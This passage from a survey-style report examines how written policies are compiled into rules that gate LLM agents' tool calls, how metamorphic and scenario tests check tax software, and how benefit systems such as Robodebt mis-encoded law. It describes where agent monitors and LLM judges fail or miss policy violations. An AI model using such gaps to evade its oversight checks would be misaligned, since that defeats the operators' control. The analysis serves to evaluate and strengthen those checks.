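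Missing rules were a bigger problem for the shop. The compiler extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A section without a rule may contain nothing to enforce, but the compiled retail rules missed some requirements. They don't restrict where the agent can send a refund or prevent it from exchanging an item for the same item. The compiler translated the clause that requires approval before any change to the database, but didn't apply it to the tool for changing a customer's address.

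The compiled rules blocked 97.4% of the calls that the hand-written rules would have blocked for the airline, and 80.5% for the shop. These figures also depend on the hand-written rules being right, and at first those rules didn't properly cover the refund and exchange clauses. When Yu and colleagues added both, the measured violation rate of the shop's agent behind the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9% of the calls that changed something, although the agent's behavior was the same. The earlier figure was lower only because the people who wrote the rules by hand had missed the same two clauses as the compiler.

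How a single ambiguous clause is read made an even larger difference. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get a "yes" before going ahead. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the changes made by the agent without a gate broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes announced together.

Yu and colleagues found many disagreements of this kind when they asked a language model for a second opinion on 160 calls. They had deliberately included many suspected violations, so the overall rate of agreement says little about ordinary calls. The reasons for disagreement are more interesting:

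| Reason | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Whether one "yes" covers several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent has to list the details first | 19 |
| The second model got the facts wrong | 30 |
| The hand-written rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

More than half of the 77 disagreements were about what the approval clause means. Witt and colleagues' coders had similar trouble with a copyright statute, but the text here was a short customer-service policy. Asking for a separate "yes" each time satisfies both readings but adds some questions. A developer can choose that for safety, but should still report which reading any error rate is based on.

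### What task success leaves out

Many studies of compiled policies report how often an agent succeeds but little about the translation from written norms into rules. Bouchekir and colleagues tested their in-car assistant three times on each of 30 hidden tasks from CAR-bench, a benchmark for such assistants. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the actions, and their system checked them against the compiled policy.

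| | With the checks | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Success in all three attempts | 53.3% | 50.0% |

On the strictest measure, the difference is 16 tasks against 15, and the experiment is too small to show a reliable improvement. The checks also slowed the assistant from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds per turn, though that delay may still be worthwhile for some tasks.

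The improved score also can't show how accurately the system translated the policy. Besides the compiled rules, the system has 25 checks, such as whether a place the assistant wants to navigate to appeared in an earlier search result, and it uses another language model to review uncertain objections. Any of these could have produced the improvement. A translation error might also have no effect on the score if none of the 30 tasks involved the mistranslated clause.

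Bouchekir and colleagues don't report how many clauses became executable rules, how many of those rules were correct, or how many the compiler downgraded to advice. If it downgraded many, much of the policy was no longer enforced. They acknowledge that their checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers a task, and suggest making more of the policy executable.

Other studies have compared model-written rules with a correct answer. Yu and colleagues cite results from AgentSpec, a system for enforcing rules on agents. In those results, rules that a language model wrote for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they seem to have missed dangerous actions more often than they blocked safe ones. Knowing how a rule fails is much more useful to an auditor than knowing that it compiles.

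Kaewsawee and colleagues counted the university permissions that a model misread as obligations. Their count is more specific still, because it shows which construct was mistranslated and how. A study could do the same for exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations. It would need enough clauses of each type, and at least two people would have to agree on what every clause means before they see the model's rules. If they interpreted the clauses afterwards, they might read the basic-economy clause the way the model did.

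## Testing compiled rules on scenario suites

A scenario suite is a set of described situations that a tester uses to compare verdicts under the source norm with those under the compiled rules. For the care robot, one scenario might be "the resident falls, hits their head and refuses help, and the robot doesn't call". Because a person can judge a situation directly from the written policy, scenarios can also test the step from prose to structured rules, which no proof can check.

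But someone or something has to supply the right verdict. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is anything that gives the correct output for a given input. An oracle for tax software would have to know exactly how much every taxpayer owes, which is what the software is supposed to work out.

Differential testing runs two versions of the same rules on the same scenarios, and a person judges only the scenarios where the versions disagree. Both versions may still be wrong when they agree, so the value of the test depends heavily on where the second version comes from.

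### Four sources of verdicts

An older implementation can supply expected results for any number of test cases. The French tax authority writes its income tax rules in its own programming language, M. Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's designers, built a new compiler for these rules with Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko, and they validated it on the authority's official test cases. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) report that the three also used a random search for errors instead of a formal proof, because of the huge number of possible inputs, the floating-point arithmetic and the compiler's optimisations.

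Official test cases work well for checking a new compiler, because it should normally give the same amounts as the one it replaces. They are weaker evidence that the M code follows the tax law. If the authority calculated the expected amounts with its existing system, a misreading of the law would affect both the expected amount and the new result, and the test would still pass.

Experts can find a provision that every program omits. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe a study by Nina Olson, then the US National Taxpayer Advocate, of tax-filing programs for the 2005 tax year. She wrote four fictitious cases, some about taxpayers who qualified for special relief after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs never told the user about the relief. Comparing the programs would have exposed the omission only if at least one of them had mentioned the relief. But expert answers are expensive, and four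 cases cover very little of a tax code.

Compiled rules can be tested against a second encoding written independently from the same text. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes how Escher and Banovic wrote their own program from Pennsylvania's benefits handbook and compared it with the state's online screening tool on households generated from census data. The state's tool classified every test household as ineligible for subsidised child care, while their program classified at least 4.6% as potentially eligible.

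Running Witt and colleagues' three encodings of the Australian Copyright Act on the same cases would also have shown which differences in their text changed a verdict. However, people who work separately can still make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues' hand-written airline rules misread the clause on basic-economy tickets in the same way as their compiled rules.

A language model can judge thousands of recorded decisions cheaply, but it may get the facts wrong, as Yu and colleagues' second model sometimes did. It may also misread the norms in the same ways as the translator.

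| Source of verdicts | Main advantage | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Older implementation | Covers any number of cases | Mistakes that the new version copies |
| Expert answers | Can reveal a provision that every program omits | Mistakes in cases nobody asked about |
| Second encoding | Covers many cases and starts again from the text | Misreadings that both encoders share |
| Language model | Can judge recorded conversations cheaply | Misreadings that translator and judge share |

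### Comparing similar taxpayers

Metamorphic testing doesn't need the right answer for any single case. The tester instead states how the answer should change when one fact changes.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations for OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program for US tax returns. Let F(x) be the refund of taxpayer x, which is negative if x owes money. Suppose x and y are identical except that x is blind and y is not. US law gives blind people a larger standard deduction, so

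F(x) ≥ F(y).

A program that gives x a smaller refund than y has an error, even if nobody knows what either refund should be.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues justify this approach with the legal doctrine of precedent, under which courts should decide similar cases alike. But the relations come from tax rules, which often treat very similar people differently. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not get the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, if their income exceeded $56,844. A relation that required similar refunds on both sides of that limit would be wrong.

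A correct relation for the income limit compares two couples who earn too much to qualify for the credit and differ only in that one claims it. They should get the same refund. In the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver, the refunds differed in every one of about 18,000 tests because the program wasn't checking the limit properly.

The team applied the relations to four annual versions of the program. They found no failures for 2018 or 2019, but seven relations failed for 2020 and six for 2021. Many of the failures involved conditions on income or filing status, some of which change from year to year.

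One program error disappeared because the law changed. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not get the earned income credit, but the program failed 16,381 of 19,936 tests of this rule. The credit became available to them in 2021, so the team changed the relation, and the program then passed every test. If the team had kept the old relation, they would have reported an error in a correct program. Tests therefore need trace links to clauses, as rules do, so that an engineer can find both when a clause is amended.

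Thousands of failed tests can have a single cause. To find it, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues train a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that separates failed tests from passed ones. US taxpayers can deduct only the part of their medical expenses above 7.5% of their income, so smaller expenses shouldn't affect the refund. For 2020, the tree linked violations of this rule to people who itemised their deductions and reported medical expenses above $13,487. The team suspects the cause was a recent update that let users choose between itemised and standard deductions.

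### A flat tax that passes

Many wrong programs can satisfy a metamorphic relation. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of a single taxpayer with $20,000 of taxable income. The tax is 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest:

0.10 × $11,600 + 0.12 × $8,400 = $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168

A faulty program charges 12% on the whole amount, which gives $2,400. People with higher incomes still pay more tax under this program, so it passes the check that tax rises with income for every pair of taxpayers.

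Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues compare rates of change across several taxpayers. As printed, their formula for this example does not reject a flat tax, although they say it does. The formula takes incomes within the 12% bracket and requires two rates of change to differ by less than 0.12. A program that applies a flat tax passes, because its two rates are equal and their difference is zero.

Another of their tests, called a threshold jump, does catch the error. It uses incomes on both sides of a bracket boundary. In their example, the rate rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525, and the test incomes are $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Let R₁ be the average rate on the income between the first and second amounts, and R₂ the average rate between the first and third. For a correct program,

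R₁ = 12%

R₂ = (0.12 × $5,525 + 0.22 × $7,475) / $13,000 = 17.75%

The test requires R₂ to be greater than R₁. Under the flat tax both are 12%, so the program fails.

Even this test checks only the shape of the tax, so it can miss wrong amounts. If a program charges 11% and 13% in the first two brackets instead of 10% and 12%, the rate still jumps at the boundary, but a taxpayer with $20,000 pays $2,368, which is $200 too much. A test case with a known correct amount would catch the error.

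Relations can be wrong too. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues first say that a blind taxpayer should owe no more than an otherwise identical sighted one, but their formula requires the blind taxpayer to owe strictly less. If neither has any income, both owe nothing, so a test using that formula would report an error in a correct program.

They use these tests in Synedrion, a system in which several language model agents write tax software together. One agent generates metamorphic tests, and another repairs the code when a test fails. The team then compared the finished programs with a reference program that they had written by hand. The hardest of their six benchmarks covers retirement and pension payments. For each setup they generated ten programs, and the worst of the ten passed these shares of the test cases:

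| Model | No metamorphic tests | Pairs of taxpayers | Rates of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

The improvement is large for all three models, which are now old. Some of it may come from the extra rounds of repair rather than the tests. On this benchmark, the version that compares rates of change used 450,134 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the version without metamorphic tests used 111,081.

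The scores also depend on the reference program, which covers the 2021 tax year. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues acknowledge that this program may contain bugs. They tested it at bracket boundaries and spot-checked parts of it against open-source tools, including OpenTaxSolver. But the earlier study had found errors in OpenTaxSolver's 2021 version, so agreement with it is weak evidence where the two overlap.

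### Ten translations of one airline policy

The limits of a language model as judge are clear from an experiment with FORGE, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a language model to translate the airline policy from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues also used. Their translation process has four checks on coverage and faithfulness:

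1. **Clause mapping.** The process splits the policy into numbered requirements and checks the trace links between requirements and rules in both directions.
2. **Back-translation.** A language model sees a rule and its clause number but not the clause, and describes the rule in English. The process then compares this description with the clause. Hiding the clause makes it less likely that the model will read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule.
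3. **Deployment assumptions.** A rule may look for the customer's messages under the wrong label and never apply, without producing any error message. The process uses recorded conversations to check what the labels and data fields really contain.
4. **Agreement with a judge.** The team records an agent working without enforcement and finds every point where FORGE would have allowed or blocked an action. A language model reads the written policy and the conversation up to that point and gives its own verdict. The process revises the rules until they agree with the judge, or until the team establishes that the judge's label was wrong.

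Palumbo and colleagues ran the process five times on recordings from ten airline tasks. They then enforced each translation while an agent attempted three other tasks, five times each. The reward is the share of these 15 attempts that succeeded.

| Policy | Task 8 | Task 43 | Task 47 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0.933 |
| Translation 2 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
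| Translation 3 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 4 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 0.867 |
| Translation 5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0.667 |
| Hand-written policy | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.000 |

The five translations averaged a reward of 0.893, and another five from an earlier version of the process averaged 0.853. Although all ten had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision, their rewards ranged from 0.533 to 1.000, with three at 1.000.

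Seven of the eight failures in the table occurred on Task 43, and in each of them the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline allows a cancellation under any of several conditions:

business class ∨ cancelled by the airline ∨ booked within 24 hours ∨ (insured ∧ covered reason)

A covered reason, such as illness or bad weather, matters only for customers who rely on travel insurance. The main defect was that the translated rules required a covered reason for every cancellation. In effect, they said

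covered reason ∧ (business class ∨ cancelled by the airline ∨ booked within 24 hours ∨ insured)

A business-class customer who has simply changed their plans can cancel under the first formula but not under the second. Some of the failures may instead come from another condition the translations added, which requires the customer's most recent message to confirm the cancellation.

Both the translated rules and the hand-written policy detect covered reasons from the customer's words, and both missed the wording in Task 43. This did no harm under the hand-written policy, because the customer could qualify in another way, but the translated rules blocked the cancellation.

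The recordings could not have revealed this defect. They contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge marked all three as violations, one because the agent hadn't verified eligibility and two because the customer hadn't confirmed. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have agreed with the judge all three times, and 300 more forbidden cancellations would not have exposed the difference. A single permitted cancellation without a covered reason would have revealed it, because the correct and defective rules give different results on that case, as with the separating pairs used to compare target languages.

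Back-translation also failed to reveal the defect, and Palumbo and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the model described each rule separately, while the mistake lay in how the rules combined. A rule that requires a covered reason looks reasonable when compared only with the insurance clause. Someone has to read all the cancellation rules together to notice that the requirement also applies to business class.

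Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the judge. It uses the same language model as the translator, so if the model consistently misreads a clause, the two will agree on the wrong verdict.

### When task success is the verdict

The reward is itself biased, because it mainly penalises rules that are too strict. A policy with no rules would never block a legitimate cancellation, and it would lose reward only if the agent then did something wrong that the benchmark detected.

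For its shop tasks, the benchmark compares the final state of the database with the expected one and sometimes checks a few statements about the conversation, so it can miss policy violations. Palumbo and colleagues examined 1,368 attempts made without enforcement and found 17 in which the agent looked up product information before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of the 17 still received full marks.

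A perfect reward therefore doesn't establish that the hand-written airline policy is faithful. The policy accepts a customer's "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about another reservation, and it omits the benchmark's rule of one tool call at a time. A customer who agrees to change one reservation could then have another cancelled without being asked. Yu and colleagues' gate would stop that cancellation because it requires a new "yes" each time.

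Yu and colleagues' replay of successful conversations has a similar bias. A suite meant to find weakened rules also needs scenarios in which the agent attempts something forbidden.

### A suite for the care robot

For the care-robot policy, the suite should contain at least one compliant case and one violation for each duty or ban. It should also contain cases for each exception and for both sides of each deadline. The cases on either side should differ in as few facts as possible, so that the cause of a wrong verdict is easier to find.

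Before writing the verdicts, the care home has to settle what the policy means. Suppose it decides that a call at exactly 2 minutes is on time, that "at once" means within 10 seconds of the missed deadline, and that a refusal ends the duty to call but still allows one. In the table, times count from the fall, and the robot does everything else correctly.

| No. | Situation | Robot's action | Correct verdict |
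|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fall | Calls at 2:00 | Complies |
| 2 | Fall | Calls at 2:01, alerts nurse at 2:10 | Breaks clause 1 only |
| 3 | Fall | Calls at 2:01, alerts nurse at 2:11 | Breaks clauses 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Fall | Never calls or alerts | Breaks clauses 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Fall, refusal | Doesn't call | Complies |
| 6 | Fall, refusal | Calls at 1:00 | Complies |
| 7 | Fall, refusal, head injury | Never calls or alerts | Breaks clauses 1 and 2 |
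| 8 | Fall, refusal, head injury | Calls at 1:00 | Complies |
| 9 | Bumped head, no fall | Doesn't call | Complies |
| 10 | No fall, no good reason | Enters bedroom | Breaks clause 3 |
| 11 | Resident choking, no fall | Enters bedroom | Complies |
| 12 | Fall | Enters bedroom | Complies |

These 12 cases expose most of the errors in the earlier versions of the policy. The logic without a clock wrongly accepts cases 2 and 3, because the robot eventually calls. The gate that blocks a call after any refusal fails cases 6 and 8. The first Catala version, which applied to any bumped head, fails case 9. The fixed list of good reasons fails case 11.

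The gate also gives no verdict in cases 4 and 7, because the robot never proposes a tool call. A tester who counts only wrong verdicts would miss both, so a missing verdict has to count as a failure whenever the correct verdict is a violation.

Cases 2 and 3 test the duty to alert the nurse only if the compiled rules give a separate verdict for each clause.

In Case 12, the robot has to try to enter the bedroom, because if the rules lock it out, its log will contain no forbidden entry and will look compliant. The tester should also repeat the case at night, with the door closed, and after a second fall, because a permission can fail in some circumstances but not others.

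Case 6 depends entirely on the care home's interpretation. If the home had decided that a refusal bans a call, the correct verdict would be a violation. The suite therefore also records the interpretation in writing, and staff can check it without reading code.

For clauses 1 and 2, the tester could also cover every combination of a few important facts. After a fall, there are four combinations of refusal and head injury. With four possibilities for the call (1:59, 2:00, 2:01 or never) and two for the nurse (alerted in time or not), this gives 32 cases. Many share the same explanation, so the care home wouldn't have to discuss them one by one.

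Metamorphic relations can extend the suite to thousands of generated cases without more verdicts from staff. For example, adding a head injury to a fall should never remove the duty to call, and delaying a call should never turn a violation of clause 1 into compliance. The 12 cases are still needed because a rule that never requires a call satisfies both relations.

### What random scenarios can show

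Random scenarios can reveal problems that designed scenarios miss because nobody thought of them. They also let testers statistically estimate how often the compiled rules are wrong.

Suppose the compiled rules give the wrong verdict in a share *p* of all situations. If a tester picks *n* situations at random and independently, the probability of seeing no wrong verdict is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If compiled rules give the wrong verdict in 1% of scenarios, the chance that 300 random scenarios reveal no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 random scenarios produce no disagreement with a reliable source of verdicts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. For other numbers of scenarios with no disagreement, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios.

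An error rate of 1% can still hide the complete loss of an exception. If the exception matters in one case out of 500, the probability that it never comes up in 300 scenarios is

(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The test would therefore miss the lost exception about 55% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,500 random scenarios. A single scenario designed to trigger the exception would reveal the loss, if someone thought to include it.

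Among couples below an income limit, those who claim a larger education credit should get at least as large a refund. When Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested OpenTaxSolver for 2020, they found 33 violations of this rule in 18,096 tests, or about one in 550. At that rate, 300 random tests would miss the error about 58% of the time. The real frequency among taxpayers could be quite different, because the search concentrated on cases that looked likely to fail.

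Their program also has a rule for when to stop testing variations of a case. It requires 90 passes in a row before accepting that at least 95% of the variations pass. The number comes from

n ≥ log(100) / −log(0.95) ≈ 90

where 100 is the strength of evidence they ask for. If only 95% of variations passed, a run of 90 passes would occur about once in 100 attempts. This is a reasonable way to decide when to move on to another case, but it would accept many programs with rare errors.

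The same arithmetic applies to FORGE's hand-written policy, which succeeded in all 15 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. But the agent attempted each of three tasks five times, so the attempts weren't fully independent, and the result is even weaker evidence of how the policy would handle other tasks.

Any estimate of the error rate also depends on how the tester generates the scenarios. If a program gives every fallen resident a 50% chance of refusing help and a 50% chance of a head injury, a quarter of the scenarios will include both. This is useful for finding errors, but the resulting error rate applies only to those artificial cases, since real residents may refuse help much less often. To estimate how often the robot will make mistakes in the care home, the tester needs scenarios that resemble the falls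 that happen there.

The scenarios must also be new, because once an engineer has repaired the rules to fit a set of scenarios, agreement on that set can no longer be used to estimate how often the rules are wrong elsewhere. FORGE's translations agreed with the judge on every recorded decision because the process revised them until they did.

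## Encoding errors found in public benefit systems

Wrongly encoded rules in public benefit systems have decided real claims for food, medical care and income, sometimes for years before anyone corrected them.

### Wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which works out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other benefits. State programmers translated the rules into decision tables, and a private contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that the tables contained more than 900 incorrect rules between the launch and April 2007. She matches many of them to the law they broke:

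| Law | Encoded rule | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid has no such income and asset limits for certain patients with breast or cervical cancer | Limits apply | Tightening |
| Pregnant women can get Medicaid | Only in "an approved facility" | Tightening |
| A drug conviction doesn't bar someone from food stamps unless the court found misuse of food stamps | Past drug problems end food stamps | Tightening |
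| Households can deduct phone charges when applying for food stamps | No deduction | Tightening |
| Students must work 20 hours a week to get food stamps | No work needed | Weakening |

In the first two rows, the programmers added a condition that isn't in the law. Someone tracing the rules back to their clauses would have found no clause for those conditions. In the other three, the rules omit part of the law. A link from the drug clause to the drug rule would have looked complete, so finding that error would have required a separate link for the limit on the ban.

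Scenario tests would have caught all five errors. Entering a student who works ten hours a week would have been enough to catch the one in the last row. But according to Citron, EDS didn't test the system for mistakes in the encoded policy, and the state piloted it for only 20 days in a few counties. A correctness proof for the engine wouldn't have caught errors in the tables.

CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in this period. Nobody knows how many came from wrong rules, because staff also entered wrong facts and the system kept no record of how it had reached each decision. The error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%.

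The errors were discovered because there were so many of them. Residents brought a class action, newspapers reported individual cases, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million for overpaid food stamps. Citron thinks the invalid rules might have gone unnoticed if the failure had been less catastrophic.

Errors weren't always fixed soon after they were found. The *Denver Post* reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the programmers didn't correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, staff entered fictitious data to get around errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. These false entries make the old case files less useful for testing, since a corrected rule can give the wrong answer when the recorded facts are wrong.

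The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) traced later errors to CBMS, including outdated financial information and wrong due dates. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes major compliance failures involving the system that repeatedly made the news. Neither source shows that mistranslated rules caused these later problems.

Other states made similar mistakes. According to a class action that Citron cites, California's system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people who hadn't completed an annual review. No law required the review, so the encoders had apparently invented an obligation. In Texas, a 2007 audit found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases, so even a tiny scenario suite can reveal errors when they are that common.

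### Questions that a form leaves out

A benefit system can also lose a provision before it applies any rule. In 2005, Florida's online application had no option for a relative claiming benefits on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such claims. Staff couldn't correct this because people had no other way to apply. New York's system left "battered qualifying alien" out of a menu for food stamps, and in 2006 a federal court ordered the city's agencies to fix the system.

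In both cases, the programmers could have encoded the eligibility rules perfectly and still excluded these applicants. A trace link therefore has to connect each condition in the law to a question on the form, as well as to a rule in the code.

Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, found missing questions and wrong rules in Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, whose child care results came up earlier as an example of testing against a second encoding. The site advises people on whether to apply for benefits. Pennsylvania refused to release its code, so Escher and Banovic tested it from the outside in four steps:

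1. They generated 68,983 realistic households from census data, using other surveys and statistical models to fill in missing details.
2. A program entered each household into the website and recorded the advice.
3. A researcher trained in both law and computer science translated the eligibility rules into Python.
4. They compared the two sets of results and looked for patterns in the disagreements.

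| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to their program | Provision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | The whole benefit |
| School meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Some income limits; foster children qualify automatically |
| Food stamps | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | A schoolchild's earnings don't count |
| Cash assistance | 2,266 | Not reported | Grandparents' income doesn't count if they claim only for the grandchildren |

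The website wrongly classified some households as eligible and others as ineligible. It showed a family of five with an income of $828,500 as qualifying for free or reduced-price school meals, although the limit was $55,815. It also rejected 16 households with foster children because it had no question about whether a child was in foster care.

Escher and Banovic found the cause of one food stamp error by changing a single fact. In a household of four, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit was $41,200, and the son's earnings shouldn't have counted, but the website's advice was that the family was ineligible. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the advice changed to "eligible". Metamorphic testing of tax software uses the same kind of comparison.

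These figures count simulated households, not people who lost benefits. The website only gives advice, and it's unknown how many real applicants used it, believed it and gave up. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, warns that people may treat a benefits calculator's output as legally accurate even when it isn't. The audit also doesn't show how long the errors lasted, because it tested the website only in September 2019.

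The comparison relies on the Python program being right. Escher and Banovic consider eligibility rules clear enough to have only one correct reading, but they used two versions for child care and two for food stamps, partly because the website didn't collect all the facts the rules require. The website gave too few people a positive answer under either version, so these two findings don't depend on which version is used. Other findings might depend on it, given how much trained coders can disagree about a statute.

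### When programmers don't return to the statute

Pennsylvania's official manual for cash assistance still described a programme for disabled people that the legislature had ended on August 1, 2019. Escher and Banovic noticed this and left the programme out. A programmer who worked only from the manual would have encoded a benefit that no longer existed.

The same danger arises when lawyers write a specification and programmers code from it without returning to the statute. If the lawyers left out an exception, every rule can still link to the specification and every test based on it can still pass. At least some rules therefore have to link directly to the law, and at least some expected verdicts have to be derived directly from it.

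Merigoux and colleagues describe a particularly bad example from France, where military pay involves 174 bonuses and supplements. Three attempts to modernise the payroll software failed, and the government scrapped the system. They blame a complete disconnect between the military statutes and the teams implementing them. As a result, one military family received a payment of 3 cents, while others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

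Merigoux and colleagues also found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while encoding the law in Catala. They worked from the legal text rather than the agency's reading of it.

### An Australian rule that outlived the law

A coded rule can also become wrong when the law changes and the code does not. In Australia, unemployed people who receive income support usually have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs. Before April 2022, the law said that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, which required them to consider the person's circumstances first, but the computer system continued to cancel payments automatically.

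The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the employment department paused them in July 2024. Another 45 people then lost payments under a related section before the department paused those cancellations too, in September. The department had developed the new law itself but hadn't updated its policies, procedures or software to match.

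The software was only partly responsible. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the officials involved didn't make the discretionary decision either. The two agencies' quality checks also missed the problem. A check that compares decisions with an agency's procedures can't detect that a procedure is outdated.

Someone who followed a trace link from the amended section to the cancellation rule when the law was amended would have found what needed to change. A refinement proof might not have helped, because the new law still allowed cancellation. The proof would have failed only if the traces had also recorded whether an official considered the person's circumstances first.

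Scenario tests have the same weakness. If a tester records only whether the payment stopped, a lawful cancellation looks the same as an unlawful one. The tester also has to check that the system waits for a person to decide.

The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

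### Robodebt

Most of the errors described so far came from mistakes or neglect by programmers and officials. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, likewise report that wrong rules in early American benefit systems came more often from mistakes or inattention. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, however, the central rule did what its designers intended.

The scheme began in 2015 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals that employers had reported for longer periods. If the total didn't match what someone had declared and they couldn't explain the difference, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. The government then raised a debt if these averages implied an overpayment, according to extracts from the official inquiry's report that the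 campaign group Self-Employed Australia published.

An invented benefit illustrates the problem. Suppose it pays $600 per fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Three people receive it for ten fortnights:

| Income | Correct total reduction | Total reduction after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $500 every fortnight | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $5,000 in one fortnight, then nothing | $600 | $2,000 |
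| $200 in five fortnights, nothing in the others | $250 | $0 |

Averaging works for the first person, whose income never changes. The second person can lose at most one fortnight's benefit, $600, but averaging spreads the income over all ten fortnights and creates a false debt of $1,400. For the third person, averaging misses a real reduction. The encoded rule no longer links each payment to the income of that fortnight.

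The averaging period could also include time when someone wasn't claiming benefits. Wages from a job that ended before the claim could then count as income during the claim.

LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that the department had used averages before Robodebt. The main legal objection to Robodebt was that it used an average as the only proof of someone's fortnightly income. The scheme also left recipients to disprove the debt, often years after they had earned the money.

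According to an estimate in *Accountability and justice*, a submission in favour of a public inquiry, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people. The government later put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The scheme stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019. In 2020, the government settled a class action and cut every debt based on averages to zero.

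A proof that the software matched the scheme's design would probably have succeeded, because averaging was the design. A scenario test based on the statute would have exposed the false debts immediately, even if it had used only the second row of the table. Australian tribunals in effect performed such tests when they ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued. Someone with authority has to stop using a rule once a check shows that it is wrong.

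The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, made several recommendations on this problem. It recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

Publishing the rule might have helped. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but he told ANU Reporter that he had thought, "they can't possibly have done that". A published rule would have shown whether the government was using averaging, although it wouldn't have forced the government to act.

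Part of Robodebt looks like an ordinary encoding failure. The scheme was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the markers on their files often lapsed. People then lost this protection even though their circumstances hadn't changed. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency document such exclusions, include them in technical specifications and stop the markers from expiring automatically. A test scenario in which a marker expires while the person is still vulnerable would have exposed the problem.

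A mistake can also become a deliberate departure over time. Colorado's rule for cancer patients may have begun as a programming error, but officials left it in place for almost two years after the newspaper report. By then, an auditor would need to ask how it had entered the code, who knew about it, and why they hadn't fixed it.

### How common are these errors?

These cases show that encoding errors happen and can last for years, but not how common they are. Journalists, lawyers and auditors mostly investigate systems that have already caused visible harm, so a rule that wrongly denies a small benefit to a few people each year may never attract attention.

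Citron's figure of more than 900 wrong rules is based on notes that accompanied corrections, so it leaves out errors that nobody had found. The figure also comes without the total number of rules. A state audit of CBMS found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases, but these errors could include typing mistakes and missing documents.

A useful estimate of the encoding error rate would require a random sample of decisions from many benefit systems, including those with no known problems. Reviewers would have to compare each decision with the law and record whether any error came from the facts, the encoded rule or the official who applied it.

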